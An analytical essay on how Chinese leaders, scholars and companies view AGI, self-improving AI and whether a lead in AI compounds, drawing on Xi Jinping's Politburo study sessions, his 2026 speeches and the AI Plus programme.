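# What Chinese leaders, scholars and AI companies say about AGI, self-improving AI and an AI race

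## The idea of a compounding lead, and who speaks for China on AI

A compounding lead in artificial intelligence is one that keeps growing because the leader's AI speeds up its research more than the follower's AI speeds up its own. Many people in American AI companies and the US government expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, and some of them conclude that a country a few months ahead at the right moment could become impossible to catch. Chow (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, gave the popular version of this idea, that the first country or company to get there cements "an unassailable lead".

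If Xi Jinping's government expects a lead in AI to compound, it has a strong reason to rush, or to seek a deal that stops the other side from rushing. If it does not, it can let American firms pay to develop the technology and then apply it in China. Chinese officials, scholars and company founders have said a good deal about this, but they do not all agree, and some speak with much more authority than others.

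### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but there is no agreed threshold. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many of them. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), can also mean just "general-purpose AI", so state plans that use it can be ambiguous.

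Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, so a program that is superhuman at one game does not count. Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent only if it could beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had worked on a single problem for ten years.

The argument linking human-level machines to superhuman ones goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

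The process Good had in mind is now called recursive self-improvement, or RSI (递归自我改进). AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that might follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as years of advances happening in months or less. RSI does not have to lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines RSI broadly enough to include cases where people still do nearly all the work, and cases where the gains soon taper off.

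### How a lead could compound

Two hypothetical labs follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and each starts from a capability of 1. In the first scenario, each lab's AI doubles in capability every twelve months, whatever level it has reached. In the second, better AI speeds up research, so the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six months and the third three months.

| Months since the leader started | Leader, fixed rate | Follower, fixed rate | Leader, rising rate | Follower, rising rate |
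|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

At the fixed rate, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. At the rising rate, it is twice as capable by month 18 and nearly three times as capable by month 21.

But the follower still reaches every level exactly six months after the leader did. The distance between the two systems on any given day grows, but the lag in months stays the same. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls the first the "capability gap" and the second the "calendar lag". A claim that China is "falling further behind" could mean either one.

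For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader needs an advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level. The usual candidate is compute, meaning the chips and computing time available to train and run models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, spells out the American version of this claim. It argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to more improvements in method. As models do more of the research themselves, this cycle speeds up, and the advantage in compute becomes a lasting lead in AI. In May 2026 the company put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thought that the right policies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had an interest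 in making this case.

A lead can also matter without getting any longer, if the leader uses it while it lasts. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Ord argues that RSI would widen the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### What could break it

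The compounding lead is a hypothesis about how AI research works, and it could fail in several places.

One bottleneck is the difficulty of the research. Better AI gives a lab more and faster researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Economists express the balance between these effects as a number, r. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, drawn from the history of three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research and r stayed that high, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. That figure relies on the strong assumption that no other bottleneck appears, and the estimates of r are based on limited data.

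Compute is the most obvious other bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the little evidence available suggests that better software cannot set off an intelligence explosion without more hardware. Better software might be enough if researchers can learn what they need about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The question matters especially for China, because a country short of chips would hit a compute bottleneck first.

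Time is another limit. In the rising-rate example, each doubling takes half as long as the last (12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5), so capability would become infinite at month 24, which cannot happen in reality. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink towards zero, but a large training run can currently take three months or more. The example can therefore hold only for a while, and people disagree about how long. Progress could also accelerate more gradually, without capability ever becoming infinite, and that would still widen the gap.

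A follower can also catch up by copying the leader. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, study its products or train on its models' outputs. In Gan's model, copying closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, on top of the follower's own research. A wider gap leaves more to copy, so copying counteracts compounding. A follower six months behind initially gets about 81% of its progress from copying. It would still need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped advancing, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. With the leader's compute, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up from a published scenario and derived the 81% from them, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements of China.

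### Helping with research, and closing the loop

AI already does much of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

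Good tools make engineers faster, and a lab full of such engineers may pull ahead, even if each generation of AI is no better than the last at making the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes a future in which AI does most of the research while people still choose the directions and judge the results from one in which AI systems design their own successors. In June 2026 the company thought the world was probably heading for the first. It had also found that once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace.

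The Chinese explainer *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* ("How is AI learning, step by step, to improve itself?", Huxiu, 2026) warns that self-improvement is not the same as self-acceleration, and offers four tests. First, the improvement must last. Second, the system must be able to find, make, test and accept changes by itself within set bounds. Third, the new version must be better than the old one at producing the next improvement. Fourth, the gains must hold up on unfamiliar tasks without any loss of control. The explainer concludes that systems had passed the first two tests by September 2026, but that there was not enough public evidence that any had passed the third. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish "weak" from "strong" recursive self-improvement and report that most loops so far level off quickly, though several of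 the experiments they rely on date from 2023 and 2024. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, agreed that the gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an explosion, but thought that newer systems were probably getting close to it.

### Who speaks in China, and with what authority

The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes Alice Miller, a veteran American analyst of Chinese official media, as saying that the authority of an official comment depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy". The table runs roughly from the top of that hierarchy down. Its entries for state bodies draw on Sheehan's 2026 map of the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*

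| Who | Part in AI policy | What a statement is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Politburo | Set the direction for everyone else | The most authoritative there is, though usually very general |
| Commissions of the Communist Party | Oversee whole fields, such as science or cyberspace, above the ministries | High, but they seldom explain themselves in public |
| State Council | Roughly a cabinet; issued the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 AI Plus programme | National policy |
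| Ministries and agencies | The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates; the Cyberspace Administration regulates; others handle science, industry and diplomacy | Often binding, within their own fields |
| Standards bodies, such as TC260 | Turn worries about risk into technical standards | A good sign of what regulators are preparing for |
| Party press: People's Daily and the journal Qiushi | Explain the Party line to officials | Depends on who signed the piece |
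| State-backed laboratories and think tanks | Test models, advise and help with drafting | Informed advice, not a decision |
| Universities | Supply ideas and expert advisers | The scholar's own view, within political limits |
| Private companies | Build most of the leading models | The company's own view, with an eye on investors and officials |

Articles in the Party press vary in authority. An editorial in People's Daily represents the Party's Central Committee. Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, often carries articles by ministers and provincial leaders, and CSIS's *Original Source* rates it a highly authoritative guide to the official position. Other articles carry what looks like a journalist's name but is the pen name of a writing team inside a Party unit. *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* lists the names of more than 20 such teams. Insiders recognise these names and know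 whose views they are reading.

*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, explains that leaders argue in internal channels and then publish the agreed result as a set phrase, or tifa (提法). Officials show loyalty by repeating the phrase word for word, so when many of them use the same sentence about AI, it may be evidence of only one decision.

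People below the top leadership still shape AI policy. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" in which Xi and Party ideology define the problem, scholars, companies and journalists argue over answers, and the bureaucracy writes the rules. Ideas move back and forth between these layers. For example, the internet company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and the term ended up in the regulation. Xi told policymakers in 2018 to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to them. But the paper is about the regulation of algorithms and chatbots, and Xi may keep closer control over a question as large as whether to race for AGI.

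Sheehan notes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, while those with power often have little experience of such talks or little desire for them. Professors and company founders speak most freely about AGI, but they rank low in authority. Top leaders' views reach outsiders mostly through readouts, the official summaries that state media publish instead of transcripts.

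### Scepticism or a hedge?

In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for AI Plus (人工智能+), the programme for applying AI across the economy. According to China Brief (2025), a publication of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, the guidelines revived an argument over whether Beijing is serious about AGI or cares only about applied AI. Much of the commentary leaned towards the second view. China Brief disagreed, and traced an interest in AGI through Party and state documents back to 2017.

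If Beijing really does put the spread of AI first, it may be because it doubts that a lead in AI compounds. In that case a lag of some months matters little, and the country that uses AI most widely gains the most. Or Beijing may fear that leads do compound, know that it is short of chips, and want to be strong in factories, robots and exports in case it loses the contest over models. Even Anthropic, which ranks model intelligence above everything else, grants that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. A government could publish much the same plans for either reason, so it is hard to tell from them which one applies to Beijing.

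## What Xi Jinping and the Politburo have said about AI

Xi Jinping has set out his views on AI mostly at study sessions of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party. An expert lectures, the members discuss the subject, and Xi gives a speech. The sessions take place roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have been on technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

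ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, explains that Party staff choose the expert for each Politburo study session and work on the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities. One professor who lectured in 2013 spent more than three months preparing, and there can be three dress rehearsals. So a session is usually a way to announce a view that Xi already holds. Two sessions, in 2018 and 2025, were devoted to AI, and a third, in January 2026, covered it as one of several future technologies. In July 2026 Xi gave two public speeches on AI.

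### October 2018

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, a year after the government published its national AI plan. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave a lecture. Xi called AI a "strategic technology" with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along behind it. Stanford University's DigiChina project translated the readout of the session in *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018).

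Xi wanted Chinese scientists to push into the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier, and China to control the core technologies itself. But much of the readout is about using AI in factories, schools, hospitals, care for the elderly, city management and policing. Xi saw China's vast quantities of data and huge market as its advantages. A couple of sentences near the end are about risk. In them, Xi asked officials to look out for potential dangers and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable".

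### April 2025

The Politburo did not hold another session on AI until 25 April 2025. By then the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and models from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had surprised people around the world. ChinaTalk noted that the April date would fit if Party staff had started a few months of preparation in January, when DeepSeek became famous.

The headline of the readout included Xi's two main demands, self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications. Neither was new, but ChinaTalk noted that applications had become far more prominent since 2018, and thought this implied more interest in spreading existing technology than in creating it. The side-by-side text in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* shows that Xi also admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technology. His remedy was to concentrate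 effort on high-end chips and basic software, with companies leading the work together with universities, research institutes and users. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* says this was the first time the top leadership had explicitly endorsed a larger role for companies, in a system that had long relied on state institutes and universities.

The word "controllable" has two meanings in this readout. Chips and software should be 自主可控 (zizhu kekong), meaning that foreigners cannot cut off the supply. AI itself should be 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), which is about how the technology behaves and how people use it. How often Xi says "controllable" is therefore a poor measure of how much he worries about safety.

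On risk, Xi went further than in 2018. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and that China needed systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, agreed in the same forum that "unprecedented" was new. But they had found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 guidelines on AI ethics and in the national emergency plan of February 2025, and they noted that Xi had not named any specific technology or scenario. Their caution looks right, because Xi has since called for almost the same monitoring, warning and response for future industries in general. The formula seems to be a standard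 way of handling technological risk, so it does not show that he had a particular danger from AI in mind.

The specialists disagreed even more about competition. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can beat the United States by adopting AI, without a race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the same text as a response to what Chinese leaders probably see as "an existential threat from falling behind". The emphasis on applications supports Loke's reading, and the passage on chips supports Triolo's. But Xi gives no reason for either in the readout, and a leader could want both.

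### Zheng Nanning's lecture

Zheng Nanning, a professor and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the 2025 lecture. Zheng specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition. In 1986, Zheng helped found an institute for AI and robotics at the university, which Geopolitechs describes as China's first dedicated AI research institution, and later started a well-known contest for self-driving vehicles. Helen Toner of CSET took the choice of an "old-school" researcher as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in large language models and AGI.

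The Politburo has not released the lecture or its slides, so outsiders can only go by what Zheng has said elsewhere. ChinaTalk found that between 2016 and 2021 he repeatedly described three challenges for the field: getting machines to learn without teachers, to perceive and understand the world as people do, and to have self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own situation and behaviour. The third goes beyond what many definitions of AGI require.

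None of the three challenges is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, although a machine that reflects on its own behaviour might correct itself. Zheng has emphasised feedback between a machine and its surroundings, and promotes "intuitive intelligence", which would let AI deal with an uncertain physical world. He has also called AI a double-edged sword and asked scientists not to join in the hype or play down real advances.

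Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on technical countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. ChinaTalk argues that Xi's chosen experts resemble the AI scientists who warn of danger more than those who dismiss it. The Politburo has therefore probably had access to such warnings, but the published readouts do not show whether either lecturer gave them at the sessions.

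### January 2026

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", with a lecture by Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The priorities were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine) and 6G mobile networks. In the readout, Xi asked officials to "guard against related risks" but did not specify them. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives the readout in Chinese and English.

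Four months later, on 1 June, Qiushi published the fuller version of Xi's speech, as Liu (2026) notes in *推动科技创新 夯实未来产业发展根基* ("Promote innovation in science and technology to strengthen the foundations of future industries"). In the speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026) ("Forward-looking planning and development of future industries"), Xi names the risks as technology running out of control (技术失控, jishu shikong), breaches of ethics and the misuse of data.

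This was a warning about new technologies as a group. Qiushi's *怎样推动未来产业发展不断取得新突破* (2026) ("How to keep achieving new breakthroughs in future industries"), a commentary on the speech, repeats the warning and lists AI, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces among the fields that need governance. The warning clearly covers AI, but Xi could have been thinking just as much of engineered organisms.

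Xi called for "extraordinary measures" to solve the "chokepoint" problems that hold future industries back, a term that in China usually refers to dependence on foreign suppliers for things like chips. But he also wanted officials to start with what was easy and close at hand, and to stop local governments from chasing fashions and burning money. The January readout had left out some of his most urgent and most cautious lines, including those on extraordinary measures, chokepoints, burning money and technology running out of control.

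### Two speeches in July 2026

In a speech to China's leading scientists and engineers on 8 July 2026, Xi put AI first among the frontier fields on which the state should focus, ahead of quantum technology and the life sciences (*在国家科学技术奖励大会、两院院士大会、中国科协第十一次全国代表大会上的讲话*; Xi, 2026). He said that events were both urging and forcing China to act, and repeated the goal of making the country a leading power in science and technology by 2035.

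The last of Xi's six points was about ethics and safety. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was becoming more apparent. He called for ethical standards and better risk assessment, monitoring, warning and emergency response, but did not mention loss of control.

On 17 July Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he had appeared there in person. The audience included foreign heads of state and government and the UN Secretary-General. Xi compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" He said AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity".

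The official English text of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) has three passages on control. Xi says governments should take seriously "the various types of inherent and secondary risks that AI may trigger" and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he says they must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Xi's call for safeguards against loss of control (失控, shikong) is stronger in the Chinese original, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), than in the English translation. In the Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve these safeguards. The translation mentions AI's "staggering speed" but doesn't link that speed to the urgency of safeguards. The pace of progress also worries people who expect an intelligence explosion, but Xi did not say what might drive that pace or what losing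 control would involve.

The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is also open to interpretation. "Inherent" (内生) means arising from within, so it could refer to flaws in the models themselves, while "secondary" (衍生) covers risks that follow from them. Xi gave no examples of either.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She thought the phrase about inherent risks might mean he worries about flaws in how models are designed. But she doubted that China's leaders are concerned about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it, meaning how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Her main evidence was an essay that Qiushi published the day before the keynote. If the essay reflects the Party's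 thinking, "human control" also includes preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI, and a country could lose that kind of control even if every machine did exactly as its owner asked.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave more weight to how prominently Xi raised AI safety. Leaders' speeches used to mention safety last or only briefly, but Xi had now featured it prominently twice in two weeks. Lu called this "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributed it to China's progress in AI. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Lu argued, China needs to engage with other countries' worries if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still makes only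 modest demands of foundation model developers.

Arcesati and Lu can both be right, since Xi can give a risk more prominence without defining it. Xi had used the same word, 失控, in front of the Politburo in January, which suggests that the warning in Shanghai was not just diplomacy for a foreign audience. However, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left the loss-of-control sentence out of *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), its English summary of the keynote, while keeping the references to inherent risks and human control. The omission is weak evidence that the sentence mattered less, because the ministry also cut most of the closing passage in which it appeared.

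Beijing's next actions will be more informative. Arcesati is watching whether technical safety research speeds up or the state only tightens its control over the industry. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She also noticed that Xi still supported open source, despite speculation that cost and safety would push Chinese companies away from it.

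### After the keynote

The Politburo met again on 30 July 2026. Its published line was to promote breakthroughs in frontier technology, develop future industries, build new pillar industries and keep upgrading traditional ones, as quoted in the People's Daily article *推动未来产业同新兴产业、传统产业相得益彰* ("Make future industries, emerging industries and traditional industries complement one another") (Han, 2026). The article also collects Xi's remarks on AI, including that places with the right conditions can explore AI, "but still have to go step by step". This is only weak evidence that Xi doesn't expect the next few months to decide everything, because he was talking about particular places and has often told local governments not to waste money on the same projects as their neighbours.

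In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the keynote's language in an article for a journal on cyberspace. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), argues that the Party worries most about AI's effect on its hold on politics. That would fit Arcesati's broad reading of "control". But a minister of state security can be expected to stress political threats, so Chen's article is better evidence of his ministry's concerns than of Xi's.

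### Self-improving AI and a decisive lead

China's leaders say AI is a strategic technology that the country must master at home, apply widely and keep under control. There is a good case for this position. If AI resembles electricity, a country gets rich by using it everywhere, and China has the factories, data and customers to do that. But China cannot count on doing so if the United States can cut off its supply of chips, or if AI becomes too dangerous to use.

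None of this depends on whether a lead in AI grows over time. In the two readouts and three speeches, Xi does not mention AGI, superintelligence or AI that improves itself, and he does not claim that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. A Politburo meeting in April 2023 did use the term 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"), in a single phrase. The table shows the statements by Xi that come closest to these ideas.

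| Statement | Closest to a decisive lead | Closest to self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study session, October 2018 | AI will help China gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology | AI will help Chinese science and technology leap ahead |
| Study session, April 2025 | China must move early and win an advantage in AI | AI should change how scientists work and speed up discovery in every field |
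| Study session, January 2026 | China should seize the commanding heights of technology and industry | Nothing |
| Science conference, 8 July 2026 | Strength in science and technology is more and more a country's core competitiveness | AI should support scientific research |
| World AI Conference, 17 July 2026 | Nothing; AI should not be one country's "solo performance" | Nothing |

Xi's strongest competitive language is from April 2025, when he used the phrase 占领先机、赢得优势. How forceful it sounds in English depends on the translator. CSIS translates it as "take the lead and gain an advantage", and CSET as "seize this critical moment and win superiority". 先机 (xianji) is an opening for whoever moves first, so Xi did think that timing mattered. But people also say timing matters for electric cars or solar panels, where an early start helps and rivals can still catch up.

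The Party journal Qiushi has gone further. Its *未来产业的根子在科技* (2026) ("The roots of future industries lie in science and technology"), a column based on an article by the science minister, Yin Hejun, argues that whoever makes original breakthroughs faster and turns them into industries will control strategic competition, and that advancing slowly means falling behind. This is close to claiming that a lead can be decisive, but the column is about future industries in general and doesn't explain how a lead in AI would compound.

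Xi comes closer to describing how a lead in AI could compound when he talks about AI for science. If AI speeds up discovery in every field, it presumably speeds up AI research too. But he presents faster science as a benefit to the whole country, and never asks what happens when AI speeds up research on AI itself.

His silence proves less in a readout than in a full speech. The January readout left out a warning that Xi had given, so the 2018 and 2025 readouts could also have left out a discussion of self-improving AI. The three speeches from 2026 are available at full length, but editors may have cut the January speech before Qiushi printed it, and the two July speeches were written for the public.

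## The view that spreading AI matters more than reaching AGI first

On the application-first view, a country gains most from AI by using it as widely as possible, and it matters much less who first builds a machine as capable as a person. Xi Jinping has called for a strong orientation towards applications but has not argued for it at length. The State Council made this a national programme, AI Plus, and several professors, economists and business leaders have since given reasons for the approach.

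### The AI Plus document

The State Council finished its AI Plus guidelines on 21 August 2025, published them five days later and addressed them to every province and ministry. CSET translated them as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The State Council wants China to integrate AI broadly and deeply with six fields by 2027. By then, it also wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) and similar applications to exceed 70%. By 2030, the rate should exceed 90% and AI should be a major source of economic growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", a goal for which the State Council gives no figure.

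The percentages are vaguely defined. The Chinese text sets a single 70% target for devices, agents "and so on" (等), although Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), a summary of a panel at Davos, gives 70% as the target for AI agents alone. The State Council does not say whether the rate counts people, households or firms, or what it was in 2025. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so China could get much of the way to 70% just by replacing old phones. Local officials have aimed to exceed the target. Chongqing's government, for example, promised in December 2025 to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027.

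| Field | What the State Council wants, for example |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science, faster discovery, AI tools for research and development |
| Industry, farming and services | AI in design, testing and production; farm robots; agents in software, finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | AI assistants, connected cars, smart homes |
| Well-being | AI tutors, help with medical diagnosis, care for the elderly, training for workers |
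| Governance | Government services, disaster warning, public security, environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

The Chinese text does not use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) or mention superintelligence or AI that improves itself. The State Council still asked for frontier research, covering basic theory, new model architectures and several technical paths at once. It also asked for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and for young scientists to explore AI's "uncharted territories".

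Before the AI Plus guidelines came out, some Americans had already concluded that Beijing was putting adoption first. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, drew that conclusion from the Politburo session of April 2025. CSET agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but denies that Beijing has played down AGI. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 supports CSET, because it calls for exploring paths towards 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The omission of AGI from the AI Plus guidelines therefore shows little beyond the purpose of that programme.

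### Gong Ke and Ren Zhengfei

Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, discussed China's "AI+" policy at Davos in January 2026. According to the rough transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he told the audience that they would find nothing about AGI or chips in the policy document. The document does mention chips, but not AGI. Gong added that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on spreading AI and making it useful in production and daily life. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports a blunter version of his view, that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI.

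On the same panel, Dowson Tong of the internet company Tencent questioned whether AGI was a useful way to think about AI. People imagine "one big supersystem", Tong said, but businesses use many kinds of model for different purposes. If that remains true, there may be no single goal to reach first. The computer scientist Li Guojie (2026) takes a related position in *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, arguing that the main goal should be trustworthy and usable AI, not AGI built on large language models.

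Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips. In November 2025 he met the coaches and winners of an international programming contest, and one coach asked how long AGI would take. Ren gave no date and replied that the United States and China have different goals, according to the minutes in Huawei's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). He said Americans are exploring AGI and superintelligence to work out what it means to be human and what society will become, while China is studying how to use AI to run mines and cement works without people on site, and to improve schools and public health.

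Ren's case depends on the size of Chinese industry. He said that AI makes a blast furnace 1% more efficient and the sorting and cleaning of coal 0.1% more precise. These gains are small, but China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year, and 0.1% of the four billion tonnes of coal he mentioned is four million tonnes. He put 98% of the value of AI in the industries that use it and 2% in IT companies. He gave no source for that split, so it is better read as a belief than as an estimate. He also advised visitors from Indonesia and Belarus to concentrate on applications, so he does not think the approach suits only China.

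Asked about quantum computing, Ren compared it to nuclear fusion. Fusion will work one day, he said, but nobody should stop building power plants to wait for it. The same reasoning would apply to AGI, and it is a good reason to use today's AI now, but not to think that AGI will matter little when it comes.

Ren has been less clear about how fast AI will develop. According to Caixin Global (2025), he told People's Daily in June 2025 that AI would develop over "decades, even centuries", which would leave plenty of time to catch up. In November he said AI was moving too fast for him to know where it would be in five to ten years. He called himself an amateur on the subject and said Huawei plans only three to five years ahead. Huawei also sells equipment for the industrial uses he recommends.

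### Yang Jianlei's essay in Hongqi Wengao

Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, made the fullest theoretical case for this view in *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势* ("Clearing away confusion to grasp the moment and the trend in AI"). The essay appeared in June 2026 in Hongqi Wengao (红旗文稿), a sister periodical of Qiushi, alongside essays by two other invited scholars. Party editors wanted officials to read it, but it is an opinion, not a statement of policy.

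Yang rejects both the fear that machines will replace people and the faith that algorithms can solve everything. Yang says AI compresses huge amounts of data, finds patterns and makes predictions, but has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. Marxists measure an economy's development by its tools of production, and Yang counts AI as a new tool of production that extends human intelligence.

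However, an AI system could give its owner a compounding lead without having a mind. I. J. Good's argument requires only a machine that is good at designing machines. Yang expects AI to speed up original science and to turn innovation from chance discovery into "computable engineering". A tool that could do this for chemistry might also do it for AI research, but Yang does not discuss that possibility.

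The essay is more persuasive on why China is well placed to use AI. Yang lists five strengths:

- the world's largest electric power industry;
- factories in every industrial category that the United Nations recognises;
- millions of manufacturers, with a great variety of settings in which to try AI out;
- plentiful data from a huge market;
- a state that can concentrate resources on long and risky research.

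Yang also acknowledges that China still depends on other countries for advanced training chips and the main software frameworks, and has too few basic researchers. Yang says Chinese engineers are good at improving what others have started, but most of the central ideas in deep learning came from the West.

Yang wants use to drive the technology (场景定义技术, "settings define technology"). He argues that solving hard problems in factories and hospitals improves algorithms, chips and software, so AI gets "smarter the more it is used" (越用越聪明). He warns against "large-model worship" and would judge progress by "intelligence density", the useful intelligence obtained from each unit of resources. But he also calls 2026–2030 a critical window for mastering core technology and wants a concentrated effort on large models and advanced chips. He sees putting use first as a way to reach the frontier as well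 as to get rich without it.

### How use could improve the models

Gong, Ren and Yang stress different parts of an argument that runs as follows:

1. AI creates value when people use it, so most of the gains go to the places that use it most.
2. Use produces data and exposes engineering problems.
3. Companies that learn from the data and solve the problems end up with better AI.
4. A country with a broad industrial base therefore gains even if it does not have the best model.

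Some evidence that using AI brings economic benefits comes from *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) ("Research report on the development of the AI industry"), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. According to the report, some carmakers now test aerodynamics with AI simulations that run 10 to 100 times faster than before and cost 60% less. More than 94% of the simulated cases come within 3% of wind-tunnel results. An appliance maker uses AI to choose settings for 85 moulding machines, and their overall effectiveness has risen by 30%. These are success stories, mostly from unnamed firms, so they show what AI can do in a factory but not how much the average factory gains from it.

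National figures are less clear. China Daily (2026) reports CAICT's estimate that China's AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, up 40% in a year. Applications made up 55% of it and grew by 22%, while the foundational segment, which includes infrastructure, made up 38% and grew by 59%. If all these growth rates are on the same basis, the share of applications fell from about 63% the year before. These figures do not refute Ren, because extra steel from a better-run furnace would not count as AI sales.

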